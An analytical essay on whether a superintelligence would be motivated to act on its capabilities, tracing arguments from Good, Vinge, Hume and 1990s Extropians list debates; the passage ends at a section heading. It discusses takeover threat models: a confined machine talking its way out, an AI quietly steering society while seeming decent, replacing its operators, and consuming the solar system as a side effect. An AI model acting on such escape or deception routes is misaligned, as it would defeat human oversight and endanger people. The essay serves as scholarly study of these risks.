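# "Why should it?": capability and motivation in arguments about what a superintelligence would do

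## What "why should it?" asks of a claim about superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind, most likely a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. People have argued since at least the 1950s about what such a machine would do, and many of the arguments rest on the inference that it will do something, such as cure every disease or kill everyone, because it could. A listener who accepts all the claims about the machine's powers can still reply "why should it?" The listener is asking what reason the machine would have to do that thing, out of everything it could do, not whether it would be morally right to do it.

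The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't specify what a superintelligence would be motivated to do. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as any intellect that far outperforms the most capable people at nearly everything, including social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. The definition concerns only performance, though one could object that "general wisdom" ordinarily includes knowing what is worth wanting. Someone could be sure that a system met this definition and still have no idea what it would do.

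### From "could" to "will"

Written out in full, the inference needs three premises:

1. Ability: the system could bring about the outcome if it tried.
2. Motive: something in the system makes it choose a course of action that leads to the outcome.
3. No obstacle: no person, rival machine or physical barrier stops it.

The motive premise can be true even if the system does not want the outcome itself. A firm that drains a marsh to build houses will kill the frogs, though nobody at the firm has any feelings about frogs. This is side-effect harm, and it requires only a motive to build houses. "Why should it hate us?" is therefore a weak reply to someone who fears a superintelligence, but that person still has to say what the machine wants that would lead it to harm people in this way.

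Some invented numbers show how much depends on motive. Suppose two people are discussing whether a future system will seize control of a country. Both put the chance that it is able to at 0.9, and the chance that nothing effective would stop it, if it were able and tried, at 0.5. The chance of the whole event is a product:

P(outcome) = P(able) × P(motive, if able) × P(no obstacle, if able and motivated)

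One forecaster puts the chance of a motive at 0.05 and gets 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.02. The other puts it at 0.8 and gets 0.36. They agree about the machine's powers (0.9) and the world's defences (0.5), but their forecasts differ by a factor of sixteen. Further evidence of ability would hardly change either forecast, since even complete certainty would only raise the higher one from 0.36 to 0.40.

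The example is rigged to give motive a wide range and fix the other two numbers, because motive is the main premise left to argue about once someone grants that a machine is superintelligent. That person has already granted most of the ability premise by definition, and a good part of the no-obstacle premise, because intelligence is useful for getting round obstacles.

The arithmetic also covers only one system. If twenty systems each had an independent chance of 0.0225, the chance that at least one of them did the thing would be 1 − 0.9775²⁰, or about 0.37, which would bring the low estimate up to roughly the other person's original one. But twenty copies of the same program would not be independent. If they all shared the same abilities and the same motive or lack of one, the chance could not exceed 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, however many copies ran.

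### Three questions in one phrase

People who ask "why should it?" may be asking why a machine should want anything, why it should harm us, or why it should help us. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

People have long doubted whether a machine could want anything at all. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) considered the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile is the better answer, because it follows the aircraft's turns and the pilot has to evade it whether or not it feels anything. But the example establishes only that a machine can behave as if it had a goal. Engineers built the missile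 to chase aircraft, so the example doesn't show whether a very capable machine must pursue a goal.

Someone who asks "Why should it harm us?" accepts that the machine has motives and is asking why those motives would be dangerous. The danger could come from malice, from competition over something both sides need, or from a project with side effects like the draining of the marsh. Each of these possibilities would need its own argument.

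People ask "why should it help us?" less often, but it is just as good a question. An optimist who expects a superintelligence to cure diseases assumes that it will want to or that it will do as it is told, and a disposition to obey is also a motive. Good makes a similar assumption in the same paper. He wrote that if America and Russia built the first two such machines, the two might hold a summit conference by satellite, where they would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine", which he thought a possible route to world government. He gave no motive for this decision, and two machines that rival governments had built for their own purposes might have good reason to stay apart. Good was aware of the general problem, since a few lines earlier he remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself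 instead.

The demand for a motive counts against both confident optimism and confident pessimism, because someone who knows nothing about a machine's motives cannot justify either forecast. If nobody can say why a superintelligence would kill people, it does not follow that it would look after them, since perhaps nobody can say why it would do that either. Few of the things a machine could want involve harming humans for its own sake, as a sceptic might point out, but at least as few involve wanting humans to flourish. A machine with no particular interest in humans could also still harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

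### Goals, and whether thinking can supply them

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to what it expects them to lead to. Suppose a man is walking to a bus stop. He wants to catch the bus to get to the pharmacy, where he can buy medicine for his daughter's fever. He wants the fever gone because he wants her to be well, and he probably has no further reason for wanting that. Her being well is a final goal, which he pursues for its own sake. Catching the bus, reaching the pharmacy and buying the medicine are instrumental goals, which he pursues because they help with something else. If a neighbour brings him the medicine, he no longer wants to catch the bus, but he still wants his daughter to be well.

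New information often changes instrumental goals. A man walking to a pharmacy learns that it has closed, so he sets off for another one. Philosophers have long disputed whether information or reasoning could ever give him a new final goal, and much of the argument about superintelligence depends on the answer.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that belief alone does not move anyone to act. Reason can tell a man what is true and what causes what, but knowing that a pharmacy sells fever medicine will not make him go there unless he already cares about a fever. Action also needs a desire (Hume's word was "passion"), and reason cannot produce one out of facts. Hume even claimed that a man who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger would not be contradicting reason. Later defenders of the view often borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's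 *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket and the lists don't match, the detective has to correct his list, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's because people act to make the world fit them. On this view, adding more beliefs never produces a desire.

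The rival view is that reason can move people by itself. Immanuel Kant thought that a rational being could recognise what reason requires and act on that recognition. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argued from ordinary prudence. A person who realises in October that he will need a warm coat in December has a reason to buy one now, though he is not cold and may not want one. If he then wants the coat, Nagel would say, he wants it because he saw the reason. A Humean will answer that he already had a standing desire for his own future comfort. The dispute seems hard to settle because the Humean can always propose another background desire, which critics consider a weakness of the theory.

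If Hume is right, greater intelligence would improve a superintelligence's beliefs and plans but wouldn't change its final goals, so anyone predicting what it will do must look for its motives in how people built or trained it. That isn't reassuring in itself, since people may give it bad goals. If the rival view is right, enough intelligence might itself produce a motive, and the premises about ability and motive would no longer be separate. Defenders of that view would still have to explain which motive reason produces, and why reasoning would motivate a machine the way it motivates them.

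### What Good and Vinge argued

Two early texts shaped much of the later discussion, and both mainly make arguments about capability. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this he meant a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work too, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, so he also offered a theory of how the brain works, modifying the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons act as units.

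Good's argument for an intelligence explosion brings in motive only in a single proviso. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility is a motive, or at least a settled disposition to choose some actions over others. This matters because the machine has to be willing to explain how to restrain it before anyone knows how. Writers who quote the passage often omit the proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) ends the quotation just before it, which leaves an argument about ability alone.

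Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1970 paper, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he considered the suggestion that operators could switch the machine off. Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines as they do with politicians. In these papers Good rightly treats motive as important, but he explains little about how anyone would get the motives right. The 1962 paper describes training a machine much as one trains a baby, by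 demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, but presents this as a way to make it intelligent. Good went on to say that such machines, "properly 'motivated'", could give useful political advice, but he did not explain how to motivate them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. By "singularity" he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the old models of the future useless. He predicted that the technical means to create such intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve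 the human brain. He based the date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. This is an inference from "could" to "will", but he supported it with a motive for the people building the machines. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a country which forbids it ensures that someone else gets there first. He gave no comparable motive for the machines themselves.

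The gap between capability and motivation is easiest to see in Vinge's argument against confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules so that people could use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute outside. Over some years of their own time, he argued, prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. This is a strong argument about ability, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Readers supply that wish because they would naturally hate being locked up, and a machine could think just as fast without having it.

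Vinge said little directly about machine motives. He denied that a machine of the kind Good described would be a "tool" for people to use, and pointed out that rabbits and robins don't use people as tools either. The comparison shows that a clever creature need not serve a less clever one, but not that it never will, since people spend years serving infants and cats. Elsewhere Vinge suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than an enhanced human, whose mind evolution had built on "fang and talon". This is the closest he came to explaining where motives come from. He also recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good though he could not find the source, that says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that the payoff from following it was hard to state, so in effect he had no firm answer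 to "why should it help us?"

Five years later, replying to critics, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and the progress that follows it would be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim concerns what the machines would want. He added that a singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He also thought it plausible that humans and superhumans could share territory, or that superhumans might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star.

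### The Extropians and their mailing list

The economist Robin Hanson had organised that exchange. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment, and thirteen did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list. The Extropians were optimists about technology who wanted to use it to overcome human limits, including death. Max More and Tom Morrow launched their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, with a print run of 50 copies according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000). The email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Goertzel, a critic who knew several members, described most of them as radical libertarians and called their outlook "libertarian transhumanism".

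Messages to the list went to every subscriber, and anyone could answer, so a student could dispute a point with a published researcher the same afternoon. Bostrom remembers the quality as very uneven, but the best exchanges as well ahead of anything in books or journals. Part of the record is not public; Muehlhauser reported that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. He wrote that the public archive begins in 1998, but a reader, Wei Dai, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. In those posts, members were already arguing about what a superintelligence would want.

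## 1996 to 1998: the Extropians list asks what a superintelligence would want

One of those arguments began on 25 August 1996, when a subscriber, Peter Voss, wrote that philosophy, ethics and psychology needed major breakthroughs before AI "outsmarts us totally". He reasoned that if people understood how they come to have values and motivate themselves, they would have a chance of building an AI that shared their purposes. Anders Sandberg (1996), then a student in Stockholm, replied the next day in *Re: Controlling AI* that it would be very hard to give an AI goals in advance, because a flexible or evolving system would probably change them. He preferred Voss's other suggestion, to build AI first as an extension of human minds. People and machines would then depend on each other, and people would remain an old but necessary part of the system, rather like the brainstem.

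Sandberg also expected machines to occupy a different niche from people, so he thought the two would compete little. Max More (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future...*, replied that there might be a dangerous period before the niches separated. (Replies kept the subject line, so most of the 1996 posts discussed below share this title and are identified by author and date.) More, who headed the Extropy Institute, guessed that superintelligence would arrive before really good robots. The machines would run on the same computer networks that people relied on for crucial services. People would have a strong position while the machines needed human hands, but the machines could still extort people on a huge scale "if they were so inclined". More therefore wanted researchers to pay attention to the values and motivations they built into the machines.

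In More's argument, control of the networks would make the machines able to extort, but their motives would determine whether they did. In another post that day, he said he would encourage researchers to build in values that made an AI less likely to destroy people or disregard their interests. He expected most of the money to go into specialised systems, for air traffic control or drug discovery, but thought someone would eventually combine them just to show it could be done. Sandberg agreed the next morning that motives mattered, but suspected they would be hard to code. He suggested bringing an AI up like a child, an idea he took from the science-fiction writer David Brin. He added that any superintelligence could work out that humans react irrationally to extortion. If people's cooperation was useful to it, but not otherwise, that would give it a reason not to try.

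### "What would they want to destroy us *for*?"

On 29 August 1996, someone asked what an AI's "needs" would be, in a reply that the archive preserves without a name. People need food and shelter, and evolution equipped them to fight or run away, but a machine might have no equivalent. The writer doubted that AIs would simply adopt their makers' values, and asked "what would they want to destroy us *for*?" The only motive the writer could suggest, not very seriously, was that machines might find people untidy.

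Five days later, on 3 September 1996, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, posted a claim about ability that left this question open. He asked readers to suppose an AI that was "positively" malicious. If it were only moderately clever and in a laboratory, someone would switch it off. But transhumanists usually had in mind a machine a million times faster than a human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. He suggested that such a machine could steer a whole society through small suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing perfectly decent throughout.

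Success would depend on whether society contained regularities that the machine could see and that people would take for coincidence, and on how near the world already was to a disaster. The disaster might be a medical experiment that happened to produce a deadly virus, or a small incident that set China and the United States against each other. Bostrom concluded that a single full-blown superhuman AI, if malicious, could more likely than not annihilate humanity within decades, even if society took precautions at first. He argued for the ability premise and much of the no-obstacle premise, but he assumed the motive.

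Nadia Reed Raven St Crow (1996) objected to the assumption the next day. St Crow agreed that a malicious superhuman AI would have dramatic effects but still wondered what would make it malicious. (St Crow mentioned having asked about an AI's needs before, so may also have written the unsigned post.) St Crow argued that a neural network that learned by correcting its errors might notice malice early and remove it. A machine that could back itself up endlessly might not see death as a threat, and its needs, perhaps electricity and circuitry, would be very different from a predator's. St Crow allowed three exceptions. A programmer might put the malice in, people might build predatory AI as a weapon, or frightened people might start dismantling machines, giving the machines a reason to fight.

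Error correction is a weak safeguard, because a network corrects itself towards whatever target its designers set. Hostility would count as an error only if it made the network miss that target. The rest of St Crow's case is better. People fight over food, territory and rank because of how they evolved, and a machine with a different history needn't fight over the same things. But this reasoning only makes malice unlikely, and the list already had an argument that didn't depend on malice.

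### Harm without malice

Dan Clemmensen (1996) had answered the unsigned question on 30 August. He wrote that a superintelligence might not want to destroy humanity, but that people might be beneath its notice and die as "a trivial side effect" of something else it was doing. In his example, the machine decides to compute faster by adding to its own mass. It gathers all the matter in the solar system, most of which is the sun, and turns it into computing parts, which Clemmensen thought "likely to be unhealthy for the humans". It might then compress those parts into a neutron star to compute faster still. His answer may be the earliest clear statement of side-effect harm in the list's public archive. St Crow, who couldn't see where malice would come from, found this kind of harm easy to picture and compared it to people paving over a forest to build a city.

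On 3 September Clemmensen argued more generally that an AI that could rapidly improve itself would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had "the active preservation of humanity" as a goal. (If it did want to destroy humanity, he expected it to need weeks, not Bostrom's decades.) If Clemmensen is right, someone who predicts a safe machine has to explain where its concern for people comes from, just as someone who predicts a malicious one has to explain its malice. He had no explanation himself, but he hoped that the machine would develop a morality that included preserving or improving people, and said he was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help to bring that about.

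Clemmensen's argument still needs a motive. The machine must want something that uses up the resources people live on, and it must want it without limit. A machine that wanted to be only somewhat more intelligent would not need the sun. Clemmensen gave two reasons to expect an unlimited appetite for intelligence. First, a machine that wants more intelligence gets better at increasing its own, so it will outpace other machines and become the only one that matters. Second, its creators probably want more intelligence themselves; why else, he asked, would they create a superintelligence? The second reason is weaker, because people might build one to cure diseases or make money. Both reasons also assume that the machine faces no serious opposition. If several powerful machines had plans for the solar system, none of them would let another dismantle it.

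Two years later, in a thread called "Who's Afraid of the SI?", Bryan Moss (1998) argued that a machine would probably not know that people were there. He imagined an AI that predicts share prices. Its owners see it as playing the stock market, but it perceives only a set of objects jumping about and finds patterns in them, as a physicist might. It has no concept of a human, so it can be neither malicious nor benevolent towards one. Moss also thought that most of the actions open to a machine would leave people unharmed. He called the picture of a superintelligence that expands and engulfs everything "completely unfounded", but added that he could be wrong.

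Moss said he had ruled out only intentional harm. A machine that didn't know about people would if anything be more likely to harm them by accident, since it wouldn't recognise them and so couldn't try to avoid them. Counting the harmless actions open to the machine doesn't help much either. Most possible routes for a road might miss a particular anthill, but a builder who wants the shortest route will still go through the anthill if it's in the way. Moss's trading program is also a poor model of a superintelligence, which by the usual definition would understand people better than they understand each other.

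### Competing projects and the usefulness of people

In *Thinking about the future...* (Forste 1996), posted on the same day, Eric Watt Forste accepted everything Bostrom had said about ability and granted that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that were its primary aim. But he doubted that it would ever conclude that doing so served its other projects. He expected it to have many aims, most of which would go faster with human cooperation, so that a taste for destruction would "rapidly get damped down by competition". He compared this to bloodlust in people, since most people who feel it also want sex, money and influence, and violence is a bad way to get those in a modern society. He expected greater intelligence to strengthen this effect, and noticed that many of the brightest people pursue several unrelated projects at once. He wondered whether he was being an ostrich and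 asked for counterarguments.

Forste's account of motive explained what would hold a destructive wish in check and why more intelligence would hold it more firmly, but it needs a mind with several aims. Two years later, in a separate discussion on the list, Billy Brown (1998) said that an AI would have a single goal system and no conflicting motivations, so its feelings would never oppose its reason. A single goal system can still weigh several aims against each other without inner struggle, so Brown's claim doesn't refute Forste's. A machine with only one aim is a harder case, because it has no other aim to damp the first. Even in a mind with several aims, damping protects people only from projects whose purpose is destruction. Clemmensen's machine, as it collects the sun, is carrying out the sort of "other project" that Forste hoped would compete with destruction.

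The question became whether those other projects would need people. In another post that evening, Forste recommended the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek, which he read as books about computation as well as law. Hayek argued that much of what a society knows is scattered among individuals, as knowledge of local conditions and opportunities, and that no central planner could collect it all. Market prices let people use this knowledge without anybody having to gather it. Forste applied this argument to a superintelligence, which by itself could only compute. To act in the world it would need senses and limbs, and it could either spend time building them or work through five billion humans, who already had good computers, good sensors and a good deal of local knowledge. It could trade with them, or enhance those who consented. Forste suggested that anyone who thought a superintelligence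 would find a flaw in Hayek's argument would be wise to find the flaw before building the superintelligence.

Clemmensen replied on 4 September that people would be useful only for a short time. He expected the first superintelligence within a decade, probably as a person working with a computer, and described what he would do as part of it. He would add computing power, take control of a large amount of money and solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of machines from individual molecules. Then he would send orders to toolmakers, hire people to build the first molecular assemblers, and let the assemblers copy themselves. Within weeks the system would have more intelligence, sensors and limbs than all of humanity. Using people requires contracts and managers, and a machine with its own robots could avoid both. He said he could find no utilitarian argument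 for keeping people, by which he seems to have meant an argument from their usefulness. He hoped that a greater intelligence would discover a compelling one.

Clemmensen's schedule was badly wrong, but the reply doesn't depend on it. If a machine cooperates with people only because they are useful, that motive will weaken as the machine becomes able to do more for itself. More had also recognized this when he said people would be in a strong position while the machines needed them for physical work. A defender of Forste could answer that trade can benefit a machine even if people are worse than it is at everything, because it can leave them the jobs they are least bad at. The economics is sound, but it only compares trading with people to leaving them alone. The machine could also take the land, energy and materials that people use, and something would have to make that unattractive.

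### Laws, deterrence and other machines

Two hours after More's first post, Robin Hanson (1996) replied that More attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. He argued that how much Americans value Mexican lives has little to do with why the United States is not usually at war with Mexico, and that fondness is not why tall people have not slaughtered short people. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. Hanson concluded that people had little to fear from AIs that owned property, were not enslaved, and had alliances with different countries and companies, except that an AI might do their job better and for less money.

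On 27 August Bostrom asked Hanson whether he meant that society largely determines people's values. Hanson said no. He meant that legal and military deterrence prevents violence across a wide variety of situations and values. On 30 August Bostrom asked whether a somewhat malicious AI would refrain from harming people because harming them was illegal and the police would come. Hanson said yes. He called it "an ancient idea" that in the worst case people would hunt the machine down and kill it, and might kill its kin as well if that did not deter it enough.

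Hanson had found an answer to "why should it help us?" that works even if the machine likes nobody. The machine obeys the law because it would lose something it wants by disobeying. Suppose a machine would gain 10 units of whatever it values from a theft and lose 100 if caught. It does better not to steal whenever the chance of being caught is above one in ten, whether it values paperclips, poetry or human misery. But if the machine is clever enough to reduce that chance to one in a thousand, it expects to gain 10 and lose 0.1, and no law with the same penalty will stop it.

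Deterrence also works only if the machine has something to lose that its pursuers can reach. St Crow's machine can copy itself endlessly and doesn't regard death as a threat. It seemed reassuring because it had no reason to fear people, but it would have no reason to fear Hanson's police either. Killing its kin would deter it only if it cared about them. Hanson's comparison with Mexico is also limited, because the United States did go to war with Mexico in 1846 and took about half its territory, when the two countries were much closer in strength than people and a superintelligence would be. His remark about jobs is hard to reconcile with his appeal to mutual dependence, because an AI that can replace every worker doesn't depend on workers.

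By 3 September Hanson had conceded that if there were one mean superhuman AI and the rest of the world was far behind it, people would be "at its mercy", as they would be if one person controlled any vastly superior weapon. But he didn't expect this to happen, because any one AI would probably be only a little ahead of the others, so they could police each other. He and Bostrom disagreed about how many powerful machines there would be and how far apart in capability. Their disagreement was about the obstacles a machine would face, and neither of them needed to settle what the machines would want.

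On 4 September 1996, Bostrom raised two objections to this. First, one AI might quickly pull ahead of the others by setting off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, and perhaps by being first to make good use of nanotechnology. It would then have won before anyone else knew there was a contest. Second, if progress was slow, other AIs would exist, but they would in effect be the first one's offspring. They might inherit its values, and could tacitly agree that it was desirable to get rid of "the human pest".

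He then listed what might make the first AI bad:

1. An accident or a programming mistake.
2. Construction by a bad group of people, for military or commercial purposes.
3. Moral convergence, in which sufficiently intelligent beings come to value the same things, possibly because values are objective, and see that annihilating humans is for the best.

Bostrom argued that in the last two cases, policing would fail even if progress were slow and the first AI had little influence on the design of the others. A group strong enough to build the first superhuman AI would become stronger by succeeding, and would probably put its own values into later machines. If moral convergence were true, every machine would reach the same conclusion independently. Policing requires police who disagree with the criminal, so Hanson's scheme could work only in the case of an accident, and only if the programmers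 of the other machines had not made the same mistake.

This was a good reply to Hanson, but Bostrom needed more argument to show that the outcomes would be bad. A company that builds an AI for profit has bad values in some respects, but it probably doesn't want its customers dead, and its competitors and its government would try to build machines of their own. Moral convergence threatens people only if the correct values condemn them. Objective values might equally require a superintelligence to look after people, and Bostrom asked whether, if it really were for the best, humanity should "perhaps let it happen". Subscribers argued about moral convergence for years afterwards, but Bostrom's proposal stayed much the same. In December 1998 another subscriber, John Clark, said that hardwired restraints were hopeless because nobody could outsmart a being vastly more intelligent than himself. Bostrom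 (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, answered that "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police", so people should choose the machines' values such that the machines would not want to do harm.

### Whether anyone can predict a superintelligence's motives

Clemmensen thought people couldn't predict a superintelligence's motives. In July 1998, a few weeks before the list took up Vinge's paper, he claimed that it was impossible to assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, provided the laws of physics allowed it. When Hanson asked what this meant, Clemmensen (1998) replied on 16 July, in *Re: The Singularity*, with seven possible motives and an action that might follow from each. A superintelligence that wanted to maximise its intelligence quickly would turn the solar system into a computer. One that wanted intellectual diversity would upload everybody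 by force and breed variations on the copies. One that wanted to die would switch itself off, and one that decided superintelligences were a bad thing would destroy itself and humanity too. One that thought humanity wonderful as it was would go into hiding and quietly prevent anyone from building another. Clemmensen asked how anyone could put probabilities on these.

The list is hard to reconcile with Clemmensen's 1996 claim that a superintelligence would likely destroy humanity as a side effect, because that forecast requires some idea of which motives are likely. He could reply that the claim covered only machines that aim to extend themselves, but he had also said that the first superintelligence would very likely be one of these.

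Hanson pointed out that most people can't calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though physicists can. Clemmensen replied on 17 July that he could look that answer up and check it from first principles, but that there were no experts on the psychology of superintelligences and even human psychology was in a poor state. Hanson also offered one of his own papers as an example of mathematical prediction about life after the singularity. Clemmensen thought the paper was well reasoned but rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about what a superintelligence would be like and what would motivate it.

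Hanson asked why anyone should assume "such a strong association between intelligence and motivations". He thought intelligence did little to change a creature's primary purposes, but changed its tactics as the creature learned which actions had which consequences. That is close to Hume's position, though Hanson presented it as an observation about creatures, not a thesis about reason. Clemmensen objected that human motives are far more complicated than those of ants, so a superintelligence's should be more complicated still. But humans also differ from ants in ancestry, body and way of life, and any of these could explain the difference in their motives.

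Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, then proposed on 20 July that two things would let people predict the motives of future beings:

- Selection effects: which motives tend to survive and spread in a given situation.
- Legacy motives: the descendants of present creatures will probably keep many of their motives, adapted to new circumstances.

Hanson tried the method on two entries from Clemmensen's list, a wish to die and a wish to spread through space. He argued that neither selection nor legacy favours a wish to die, except perhaps where an old motive has strange effects in a new setting. Both favour spreading, because those who spread leave more descendants and because living creatures have always tended to spread. He gave intelligence two smaller effects. Creatures that want selection to favour them can predict what it will favour and adopt it sooner, and a clever creature may try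 to reduce its inherited preferences to a few simple principles. Hanson saw no other reason to expect greater intelligence to change motives much.

Clemmensen answered the same evening that selection applies to populations, and requires replication and mutation. He doubted there would be a population of superintelligences, and said only one mattered, "the one generated in our singularity". The two men had already disagreed in 1996 about how many there would be, and the list had discussed the issue again that spring. Clemmensen wrote in May that a person working with a computer could expand the computer's part so fast that the first superintelligence might well take over the world before there was a second, which he called the "spike". Sandberg preferred a "swell", which Clemmensen summarised as involving much of the research community or even society as a whole, taking perhaps a decade, and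 probably leaving a large number of superintelligences. Hanson's selection effects need a population, so they are a reasonable guide after a swell but not after a spike, at least until the machine makes copies of itself.

The spike weakens the idea of legacy motives less. A superintelligence that began as a person with a very large computer would start with that person's motives. Clemmensen relied on this in 1996 when he argued that it would want more intelligence because its creator did. For a program written from scratch, the legacy is whatever the programmer puts in, deliberately or not, and Hanson's rule is less useful for predicting what that will be.

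Clemmensen also objected that a superintelligence would control its own motives, so it might choose not to keep the ones it inherited. In brackets, he defined "choose to" as "be motivated to". The difficulty is that, by this definition, a machine drops an old motive because of some other motive, which must also have come from somewhere. Clemmensen said that by his own rules he could not assign a probability to the outcome either way. Others on the list had been arguing since 1997 about what would happen if a mind could rewire its own desires.

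### "But why would it _want_ to do anything?"

In December 1998 the list was discussing an AI design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a nineteen-year-old who wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible. Yudkowsky (1998) was arguing with Bostrom about whether a superintelligence would be moral of its own accord when a subscriber who signed himself Samael questioned whether it would want anything at all. Samael remarked that programmers have to design a program to do something, so an AI would have a goal only if someone gave it one or sloppy programming produced one by accident.

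Brown replied on 9 December that Yudkowsky's AI would be able to create its own goals. Its programmers would supply some assumptions to start it off, which it could discard if it found them to be false. "But why would it _want_ to do anything?" Samael asked. He wanted to know what would stop it from concluding that life was pointless and turning itself off.

Yudkowsky answered "Absolutely nothing" on 10 December. In his design, the AI would work out its goals through a chain of reasoning he called Interim logic. He thought that if the programmers had made a mistake in this logic, or the AI came to a strange conclusion, the reasoning would most likely collapse and the AI would shut down. He considered this a merit and compared it to a fail-safe design in engineering. It would be a merit if errors tended to leave the machine with no goal rather than a wrong one, but Yudkowsky asserted this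 without showing it. Also, if a program keeps shutting itself down, its developers will usually change it until it stays on.

Clemmensen gave Samael a different answer, and quoted it again in a post of 14 December 1998. He argued that nothing prevents a particular AI from deciding that life is pointless, but that this won't stop the singularity unless it happens to every AI, since it takes only one that "decides to extend itself rather than terminating". On 9 December he had written that such an AI would arise because different researchers will choose different goals, and at least one will choose "enhance your intelligence", which is what the researcher was after in the first place.

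This argument supplies a motive without claiming that intelligence produces one or that most machines will have it. Small independent chances add up here too. If a hundred research groups each had a 3 per cent chance of giving their program that goal, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 95 per cent. Research groups do copy each other, but they are much more independent than copies of a single program. Clemmensen was now using a kind of selection himself. It required many attempts and a rule that only those that extend themselves count, but no replication or mutation.

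Clemmensen's argument needed more than this goal. He assumed that the program could increase its effective intelligence just by using more computers, and that plenty would be available. That is a claim about ability, and if each added computer brought less improvement than the last, the one ambitious program might never get far ahead. He also assumed that neither the other ninety-nine groups nor their machines would stop it, which Hanson had disputed in 1996. And a machine that wants to extend itself has no particular wish to harm anyone, so Clemmensen still needed his earlier argument about side effects to explain how a disaster would follow.

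Samael did not expect machines to switch themselves off either. He expected programmers to give them strong goals that they would not think about. Clemmensen replied that this would work only if every AI were unable to alter its goals, and that most researchers would be tempted to let an AI program itself. In a response that Clemmensen quoted on 15 December 1998, Samael argued that an agent must have a reason to do something before it does it. An agent with an overarching goal may therefore change its subgoals to reach that goal, but it has no reason to change the overarching goal itself. He asked why a machine given the motive "Painting things red is good" would give it up, or why it would care about becoming more intelligent. He considered intelligence just another trait, only as important as the machine's programming made it.

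Clemmensen did not dispute that the machine would keep its goal. He said it would know that it used intelligence to pursue that goal, so increasing its intelligence was "an obvious subgoal to just about any other goal". A machine with the goal of painting things red will paint more of them if it can invent better paint and faster sprayers. Almost ten years later, Steve Omohundro built a general theory on this sort of reasoning. Clemmensen's claim is too strong, because a machine told to paint one fence would finish the fence long before it finished redesigning itself. The claim is much more plausible for goals that the machine can always pursue further.

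Clemmensen also complained that Samael still hadn't said why no researcher anywhere would make increased intelligence the overriding goal, or build an AI that could modify its goals. Samael's principle that an agent never has a reason to give up its overarching goal is no reassurance about the first possibility, because it implies that a machine told to increase its own intelligence would keep that goal too.

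## 1997 to 2004: would a superintelligence rewrite its motives or reason its way to morality?

Bostrom (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, considered a machine that could change any part of itself, including whatever makes it want things. This was almost two years before Samael argued that an agent has no reason to change its overarching goal. Bostrom called a machine "autopotent" if it had complete power over itself and complete knowledge of itself. The power might come from a robot arm that lets the machine rewire its circuits, or from the ability to edit its own program. By complete knowledge he meant a good general understanding of its own design, like the understanding of the brain that a superb neuroscientist might one day have. He thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, because they would easily learn how they worked, and people might let them alter themselves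 or fail to stop them.

### Pleasure and outside results

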